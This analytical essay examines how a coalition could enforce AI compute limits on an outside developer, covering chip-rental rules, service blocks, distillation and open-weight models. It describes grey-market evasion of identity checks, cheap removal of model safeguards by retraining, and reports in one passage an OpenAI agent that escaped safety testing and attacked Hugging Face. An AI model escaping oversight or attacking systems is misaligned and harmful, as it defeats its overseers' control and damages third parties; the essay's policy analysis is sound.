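The threshold looks sensible for BIS's purpose. A developer limited to 750 chips would need 12 years for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which is too long to compete at that scale. But better training methods would weaken the threshold. MIRI relies on an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continues, a developer starting two years from now could match the capability of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run with 750 chips in about 16 months.

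The American threshold is far too high to enforce the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could stay under the threshold and still exceed the ceiling in six weeks, or train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in six months. To make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP take a full year, a coalition would have to set the threshold at about 90 H100s, which is eleven or twelve ordinary servers. Many universities and hospitals would then have to prove who their users are.

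### The first reports of delay

Reuters reported on 26 November that two Chinese developers expected delays (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model about every six months, but expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

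Reuters' unnamed sources also said that American companies have become better at stopping Chinese developers from distilling their models, and one said this was part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly explain much of a delay that had already happened. The source attributed a further delay to the rule, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the distillation safeguards would matter sooner, because developers use other models' answers for the later stages of training, while the loss of rented chips would hurt the huge first stage that a new flagship requires.

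The forecasts for Moonshot are more informative. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, and Reuters' source said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150m deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips.

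The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list. None of this yet shows a measured effect on any model. Z.ai and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters, and the licence deadline for existing data centres is still more than two months away.

Even the sources predict a delay of only several months. That might matter a lot to a government trying to stay ahead. ChinaTalk, which called the measure a landmark, estimated the gain for the United States at six months. A coalition that wanted to prevent a model from being built at all would have to keep extending the delay by tightening its rules as the developer adapted.

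### What a developer can use instead

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what its developers can use for the most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. Losing all of it would set those developers back severely, but they would still have the other two-thirds.

Some of the remainder got there illegally. American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with using a front company to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, in at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore's police had arrested nine people in a similar case that February. The House committee lists these and other cases but gives no total, and prosecutions are a poor basis for one because they involve only smugglers who got caught. ChinaTalk mentions that Will DePue, formerly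 of OpenAI, found signs in six leading models that the four Chinese developers behind them had used Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

The new rule may make smuggling more attractive by closing the easier route. Customer checks can also fail, because owners can hide behind shell companies and a developer can spread its work among providers so that no single one sees all of it. Tan pointed out that American auditors already consider BIS overstretched by checks on physical shipments.

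The United States also permits some legal chip sales to China. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case, and a condition in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American users. According to the House committee, Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could total more than 400,000 chips, though Bessent said in November that few orders had come.

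Domestic chips are the most important alternative in the long run. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Software adds to the difficulty because most Chinese firms still build on Nvidia's CUDA, and about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer incompatible replacements. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first and China to become harder to cut off later.

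Chatham House argues that restricting chips is becoming a less effective control because developers can make better models with more efficient designs. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model for much less money than its American competitors. Similarly, Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matches models three or four times its size. The House committee disputes the DeepSeek example because it found that the company had trained on restricted Nvidia chips and drawn on American models. Both can be partly right. Efficient designs let a developer do more with the chips it has, but they also help competitors that have more chips.

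Moonshot has also been looking for computing power in Europe. The American rule applies there, so a European provider with Nvidia chips would need a licence to rent Moonshot more than the threshold. A data centre in Virginia would not need one, because the rule covers only facilities outside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided American data centres because Washington can more easily collect intelligence there. He sees this as one reason to hesitate over banning rentals, since a ban would also cut off a source of information about what Chinese developers are doing.

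The members of an AI agreement would have even more reason to hesitate before barring Lab A from renting chips in their countries, because their inspectors could watch its training there and the host country could switch the chips off. But a member that collected the rent without inspecting the training would be helping Lab A avoid the agreement.

For Lab A, with 20,000 chips already running in a non-member country, the timetable could matter more than any of these alternatives. Its landlord would be about 26 times over the American threshold. If the coalition gave existing operators 90 days to get a licence, as BIS did, Lab A could perform 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the deadline, which is more than half of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run and 54 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

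Even then, the American penalty for missing the deadline is a restriction on future exports. The landlord would lose its next delivery of chips, but those already installed would keep working. A landlord on the small island, with one tenant and no plans to expand, might keep that tenant. A landlord in the Gulf, with dozens of other tenants waiting for newer chips, would probably tell Lab A to leave.

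## Can online AI services be blocked at the border?

Customs officers can't inspect a hosted AI service the way they inspect a crate of chips, because the service reaches its users as encrypted internet traffic. To keep out Lab A's chatbot, a member government therefore has to give orders to the companies that connect the lab with its customers. To keep Lab A from using members' models, the government has to rely on the companies that run those models to identify their customers.

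### Where a government can step in

Most people install apps from a store run by Apple or Google, and both companies can remove an app in one country while leaving it up elsewhere. Removal stops new installations, but copies already on phones usually keep working, and so does the website. To block the website, a government needs the help of internet providers. They can refuse to look up the site's address, but users can get around this by changing a setting. They can also drop all traffic to the site's servers, but this may cut off unrelated sites on the same servers. A VPN gets past both methods because the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN company.

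Banks and card networks can refuse to process subscription payments to the lab. This costs the lab money even if people can still reach the service, but it doesn't prevent free use.

Businesses are easier to control because a government can check their contracts and computer logs. In public procurement, the government is the customer and can stop buying.

US lawmakers have started with government procurement. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that Chinese models were still legal to sell commercially. But two members of the House had introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill had a similar ban for the Department of Defense, covering ten named Chinese companies and others.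 Neither was law at that point.

If such a rule passed, a software company with one federal contract might drop Chinese models for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. A coalition could get the same effect from an agreement on government purchasing, which its members would probably accept more readily than a ban on private use.

### Blocks in Italy, South Korea, Germany and Brazil

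Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI carried out the block itself by turning away users in Italy. It restored the service at the end of the month after responding to the authority's concerns.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using data on over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The data covered the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it began. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of the Italians' work, although they closed slightly fewer reported bugs and tasks. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce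 something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because they spent less time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

This result replaced a more dramatic one. In April 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* reported that output fell by about 50% for two working days. It measured output by software releases, which are rare events, in a sample of about 8,000 programmers. Separately, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

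The studies agree more on how people reacted. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the share of Google searches about VPNs in Italy was 52 percentage points higher on the first working day of the ban than the pattern in other EU countries predicted, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. They also found about 9% more users of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. *Beyond Code* also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to normal once it ended. But neither study's data show how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT. Italians also needed VPNs less than the searches suggest, since they could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

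DeepSeek was less cooperative than OpenAI. When the Italian authority asked in January 2025 how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the privacy regulator's request and resumed them in April after revising its privacy terms. People who already had the app could keep using it.

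In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection. She left the two companies to decide whether to remove it. Italy's regulator, applying the same EU privacy law, ordered a block. Members of an AI agreement could easily differ in the same way if each enforced a common ban through its own regulators.

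On 30 August 2024, Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered internet providers to block the social network X after it failed to name a legal representative in the country. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to get around the block. The order initially told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps, but he withdrew that part the same day.

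Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X, at first refused to block the site but then complied. In September, X briefly became available again to many Brazilians when it began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many other websites. Internet providers could not block X's new addresses without blocking some of those sites too. X eventually named a representative, paid its fines and blocked the accounts the judge had objected to, and the court lifted the ban on 8 October.

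X wanted its Brazilian users back, and the court had already frozen Starlink's accounts in Brazil. Lab A might have no assets in member countries to freeze. The members would also be asking for much more than these governments did. OpenAI got back into Italy, and DeepSeek into South Korea, by changing how they handled or explained their use of data, and X had to obey court orders it disliked. Lab A would have to give up training its most advanced models, and it might value that training more than $700m a year in sales.

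### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission is not known to have ordered any model off the market.

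This is the closest existing equivalent to a coalition denying market access, because one body can decide for 27 countries. But the Commission's powers apply to models that break the Act or create a serious risk, and it would need a new law to exclude Lab A merely because its host country had not joined an agreement. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which Lab A's chips could perform in under three weeks. Such a model may stay on the market if its developer tests it, reports serious incidents and meets the Act's other requirements.

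The fine would be at most $30m for Lab A, about a twentieth of its sales to businesses in member countries. It would be hard to collect from a company without staff or assets in the EU. If Lab A ignored the Commission, keeping its service out would probably depend on national authorities, app stores and internet providers, as in DeepSeek's case.

### Why firms are easier to block than people

A VPN costs a few dollars a month, and someone who uses one at home to reach a banned chatbot takes little risk. Brazil threatened large fines for using a VPN to get around a ban, but finding violators would mean monitoring citizens' connections, which few democracies would want to do.

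A bank that wanted to keep using Lab A despite the ban would have to hide this from its auditors and regulator, and trust every employee who knew to keep quiet. Kreitmeir and Raschky pointed out that many companies already forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks. Businesses also want things a VPN can't provide, such as an enforceable contract and a connection they can build into their own software. A bank would usually find it cheaper to switch to a permitted model, if a good one exists. The ban would be harder to enforce if Lab A's models were much better than anything the agreement allowed, because a firm might then move some of its work to an office in a non-member country.

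Suppose a ban stops 95% of Lab A's business sales and 50% of its consumer sales in member countries. Both rates are assumptions, because the Italian studies measured searches and code rather than sales.

| Lab A's customers | Sales before the ban | Sales lost | Sales left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses in member countries | $600m | $570m | $30m |
| Consumers in member countries | $100m | $50m | $50m |
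| Rest of the world | $300m | none | $300m |
| Total | $1bn | $620m | $380m |

VPNs make little difference to this result. Even if they defeated the consumer ban completely, Lab A would still lose $570m. The share of business sales stopped matters much more. If it were only half, the loss would fall to $350m.

Running 20,000 chips all year at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each would cost Lab A about $350m. Out of $380m, that would leave $30m for salaries and everything else, so Lab A would have to shrink or find money elsewhere. The ban would do less damage to a company that already relied on investors' money, as many AI developers do.

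### Keeping outside developers away from members' models

Lab A may also want to use a member company's model to write its code, or to improve its own model through distillation. To prevent this, the provider can start with a location block, which checks whether a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card come from a permitted country. But customers can hide their address with a VPN and buy the phone number and card from middlemen.

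An ownership rule instead restricts access based on who controls the company behind the account. American providers differ on this, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not sell to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

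The looser policies have let large Chinese companies gain access. The Atlantic Council cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists the parent companies as probably linked to China's military, but the sales were legal because US export controls on AI did not cover such subsidiaries. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users in June over suspected distillation. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips is based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a coalition could require the same check for anyone who buys access to a model.

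Spyware makers have responded to uneven export rules by setting up subsidiaries in countries with looser controls. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and of technology with military uses, but some states never joined and others enforced the controls loosely. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

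Identity checks are harder to fool because they ask for a document or a live scan of a person's face, but people still get past them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that supplies customers in mainland China with foreign phone numbers, payment services and false identity documents. If those fail, agents recruit people in low-income countries to take the checks in person. The customers include students, professors and programmers, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Part of the discount comes from selling records of their conversations to Chinese AI developers, who can therefore get a model's answers without opening an account.

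Companies seem to evade these blocks at least as well as individuals do, although they are easier to police than individuals when their own government bans a foreign service. A German bank that secretly used Lab A would be breaking German law and would be supervised by a German regulator, whereas a Chinese developer that uses Claude is breaking an American company's terms of service, and China's government has defended developers accused of distillation. Lab A would be in a similar position to the Chinese developer if its host country refused to help the members.

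### What Anthropic says it has caught

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five of them. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

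| Developer | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

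These are Anthropic's own claims, and outsiders can't inspect the internet addresses, payment details and other records it used to attribute the accounts. The company has a commercial interest in hindering cheaper rivals. It has also long supported chip controls on China, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The growth between February and September could partly reflect better detection. The counts also include more than training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work.

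The accused companies have said little. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to questions from the American broadcaster CNBC, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Moonshot did answer a related accusation from Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who said in July that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. The company told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, The Indian Express reported. This explanation doesn't directly address whether Moonshot used Claude. The US Treasury has threatened sanctions over the accusations, and China's commerce ministry says they have no factual or legal basis.

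### Better defences and a blunter one

Semafor's technology editor argued that governments can't stop software at the border and that companies need to strengthen their own defences. Anthropic has tried to do this, and reports in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. The company now makes it harder to extract the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and looks for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, by Anthropic's figures, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or some 850 each.

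Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these results, though the defences may already have contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. CTB with Zhou Zhou listed lost revenue, disruption to legitimate customers and considerable engineering work as drawbacks of the defences.

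A 90% cut would still leave a determined developer with a lot of material. If the cut applied to the number of exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would fall to about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic's research found that a developer could gain substantially from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

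Distillers can also switch providers. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. A coalition would therefore need a common minimum standard for every provider on its territory. Otherwise Lab A could use the provider with the weakest safeguards, and that provider would earn extra revenue as a result.

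In June 2026 the US government tried a much blunter method, a Commerce Department directive against access by foreign nationals to Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic suspended access to comply. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and service resumed on 1 July. Uren thought the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped practically everyone from using the models. A provider usually knows a customer's card and phone number, but neither proves nationality, so excluding foreigners is hard without checking every user's passport.

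Members could reserve such checks for their most capable models, or not offer those models to the public at all. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. A provider that restricts access this way loses most of its potential sales. An agreement could require the same of its competitors in other member countries, which would make the provider more willing to accept the restriction.

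How much the members should give up for this protection depends on whether their agreement lets them keep improving their models. Chinese developers can keep learning from American models because American companies keep releasing better ones. If an agreement froze members' models at their current level, Lab A could use distillation to catch up more cheaply, but it would need its own research and computing power to get much further. Under an agreement like O'Keefe's, which lets members keep improving their models under safety rules, each new release would give Lab A a better model to copy.

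## What can be done about models anyone can download?

A member government can cut off a hosted service because the service needs a live connection to its developer's servers. Open weights need a connection only for the download. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common technique that somewhat reduces quality, it would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

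Once someone downloads a Moonshot model, the copy runs offline. Its owner can retrain it, rename it and pass it on, and Moonshot could not recall it even if the Chinese government told it to. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compared this problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5bn to remove from American networks. Downloaded models are harder for inspectors to find than radios on masts, because a company can build a model into a product without disclosing where it came from. Replacing the model later can take months.

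Adapted copies are already very common. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository, build on them, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A member of the agreement that wanted all Qwen-based models removed from the site would first have to identify them.

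The developer's safeguards also can't be relied on once a model has been downloaded. The committees reported that a few thousand dollars of computing would remove them from Zhipu's newest model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes (cited in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

### Whom the members can still press

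Tom's Hardware, a technology site, wrote that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible. That is probably true of private use. But a company that wants to earn money with a model has to deal with people whom a government can reach.

Members could order repositories on their territory to delete Lab A's models. Determined users would download a copy from a repository in a non-member country or from a file-sharing network. Removal would mostly affect casual users and firms whose software downloads models automatically.

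Cloud companies matter more, because the largest models need far more than a laptop. Even at 4 bits per parameter, K3 would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Renting those at $2 an hour per chip costs $36 an hour, which would stop very few people, but the owner of the chips would have to agree. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared groups of chips, members would know about most of the places in their territory where K3 could run at full speed. A model of 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, would fit on five H100s, few enough to go undeclared. Much smaller models run on ordinary computers with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

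Some firms that build products on the weights are easier to regulate than others. Airbnb, the rental platform, uses Qwen in its customer-service agent and runs Chinese models only through approved American hosts, it told Reuters. A rule for the hosts would therefore affect Airbnb without anyone inspecting its software. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model, so its product contains the Chinese weights in altered form. The Senate's draft defence bill tries to cover such cases by including in its Department of Defense ban any model "substantially derived" from a listed company's through retraining, distillation, compression or merging, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. An official buying software would still depend on the seller's honesty. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill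 of materials" among the House committees' twelve recommendations, which would at least require sellers to say whether their products contain such models.

Government agencies can refuse to use these models. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees want to extend the exclusion to other Chinese models, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. But Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

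Someone running a small model at home is mostly out of reach. The police could find the copy only by searching the computer.

### Making hosts liable

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Trump has not issued it.

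Few hosts could honestly give such a guarantee. Senator Tom Cotton, who wants to ban Chinese models for federal agencies and contractors, warned that the weights may contain backdoors and that auditing "produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. If he is right, lawyers at a cautious cloud company would advise against hosting any Chinese model, and the order would work much like a ban. A bolder company might buy insurance and raise its prices to cover the cost. It would have room to do so, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text in which providers bill) through an API.

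The reported terms leave it unclear whether a firm that runs a model on its own servers counts as a host. If it doesn't, the order would push large firms towards running their own copies, and outsiders would see less of how the models are used.

The order would make a cloud host pay if a model it hosted caused a security breach. A coalition could copy this rule fairly easily, since a small number of companies provide most cloud computing. Every large member would have to adopt it, or the hosting would move to members that had not. The rule also has a different purpose from an AI agreement, because the host's liability doesn't depend on how much computing went into training the model. Lab A could break the members' limits and still produce a model that never caused a breach, so no host would have to pay. Members would need to add a condition about how the developer trained the model, and a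 host can't check that from the weights.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration accused Moonshot of distillation and returned to ideas it had shelved the year before, including putting Chinese labs on the Entity List. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some listings seemed certain.

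Zhipu is on the US Entity List, but Americans still use its models because the list restricts what people may supply to the company. This suggests that listing a developer does not cut off access to its open weights, although a source close to the administration told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Whether downloading a published file could break the rules is a legal question.

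In August the US administration told American companies that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The testing framework also explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One of Axios' sources said China doesn't care about staying in the US government's "good graces". The same would be true of any developer outside the agreement that wanted nothing from its members.

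There was no general ban as of late November. Most recently, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Reuters' sources described it as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

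The industry is split over restricting open models, and a coalition should expect a similar split among its members. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the administration could create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, replied that the leading American labs wanted the government to remove their open-source competition. Countries with strong closed developers would gain customers from a ban, while countries that only buy AI would pay higher prices.

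### How widely used and how far behind?

Evidence on adoption usually comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October, Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter.

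OpenRouter's figures are a poor measure of the whole American economy, and nobody has a reliable total. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around for price, while a large bank probably buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the 60% may well overstate Chinese models' share of paid use. But OpenRouter can't track copies that firms run on their own machines, and the House committees warned that its figures could "drastically understate" how common the models are.

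Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones mostly fall between four and eight months:

| Who measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about eight months behind |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | level with an American model about six months older |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | leading open-weight models, cyber skills only | four to seven months behind |

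*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the British figure, and the National Law Review reported the American ones. The gap depends on the task. K3 topped a coding leaderboard, but the British institute and CAISI jointly found it significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

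In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. However, five months is within the British range, and the test came from a competitor.

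The lag between closed and downloadable models gives an agreement's members time to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks in January, hospitals have until about summer to prepare for a similar model that anyone can download. This assumes the members' own models stay ahead. If the agreement froze their development, Lab A might eventually release a model with abilities that no defender had seen before.

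### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing attacked Hugging Face. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to contain the attack because the guardrails on American closed models were too strong. Closed providers train their models to refuse requests that look like hacking, and analyzing an intruder's code can look similar. Hugging Face could run the open model without asking permission.

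A ban on using Chinese weights would have stopped Hugging Face, which obeys the law, from using this tool, but it would not have stopped criminals. In late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Members that banned such models would have to make sure their defenders had something at least as useful.

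Members could give vetted defenders closed models with fewer refusals, or pay for open models of their own. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI already publish open models, but Uren judges them worse than Chinese ones. The House committees recommend a national programme that would give American developers public computing power and guaranteed federal customers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in one incident is weak evidence that defenders need Chinese models in particular, since the company may have picked it because it was the best open model available.

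### Does restricting open weights make anyone safer?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions move AI use to places nobody can inspect unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. Many countries can't train models of their own and depend on downloading someone else's. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips.

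The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerns chatbots rather than downloaded weights. It also doesn't measure how many more employees would have used the tools without the prohibition, so the bans may have reduced use even if many employees broke them.

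Gomes also points out that retraining can remove the safeguards from closed models. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using the company's own retraining service. But OpenAI can withdraw a retrained model and close the customer's account, while nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said at a Chinese AI forum in July that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and makes its safeguards easier to remove. He said developers should therefore test their models, share those that are not too dangerous and hold back the rest.

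Gomes and Bengio disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments apply at different times. Once a model is out, banning its use does little to stop attackers and deprives careful users, as Gomes would predict. A developer that withholds a dangerous model keeps it from attackers and makes such a ban unnecessary. Members of an agreement therefore have the most to gain before release, when the decision belongs to a developer the agreement does not bind.

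The host government may be able to intervene. China reviews models for safety and content before release, although its rules don't cover what users do to a model afterwards. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, thinks China could plausibly reconsider open releases of its most advanced models, though she thinks the bar for doing so is high. The small island where Lab A is based would probably not review models before release.

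Members could also give Lab A a reason to be careful. Just Security's contributors propose that any model, open or closed, should pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it can enter the American market. If members adopted this, a lab that published an untested model would lose its hosts and business customers there, though this would deter only a lab that needs their money.

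### What a market ban costs an open-weight developer

A firm that runs a free copy of Lab A's model pays Lab A nothing. Rival hosts can also sell access to the same weights without having paid for the research, so Lab A can't charge much more for its own hosted version than the computing costs.

Suppose Lab A published everything and its sales fell from $1bn to $200m, with the same mix of customers, while investors or a government covered the other $800m of its $1bn budget. At the rates assumed earlier, a ban stops 62% of sales. It would cost Lab A $124m, or about 12% of its budget, compared with $620m, or 62%, if the lab had stayed closed.

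Much then depends on who provides the $800m. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and a backer with that aim may not mind losing sales. A private investor probably expects the free models to bring in paying customers eventually, and would worry more about losing the richest markets.

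Some developers have begun to charge for their weights, using new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate contracts. Members of the international agreement could forbid their companies to sign these contracts, so sanctions can hurt a developer more as it starts to earn money from its weights. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models.

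A ban could also make a closed developer more willing to publish. Lab A keeps its best models private because it can charge for them. Publishing them would put up to $1bn of annual sales at risk before a ban, but only up to $380m after one. The free weights would still reach users in member countries and undercut the companies there that pay for compliance. Members that worry most about dangerous weights might do better to let Lab A keep some sales that publishing would put at risk.

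### The next model

Members can do little about weights that are already public, but to produce better models a developer needs chips and often other firms' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of Chinese developers' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and named six companies. They said it significantly shortened development and cut its cost, but gave no estimate of how much in their summary. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the House of Representatives has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. If the bill became law, it would give the November chip rule a firmer legal basis.

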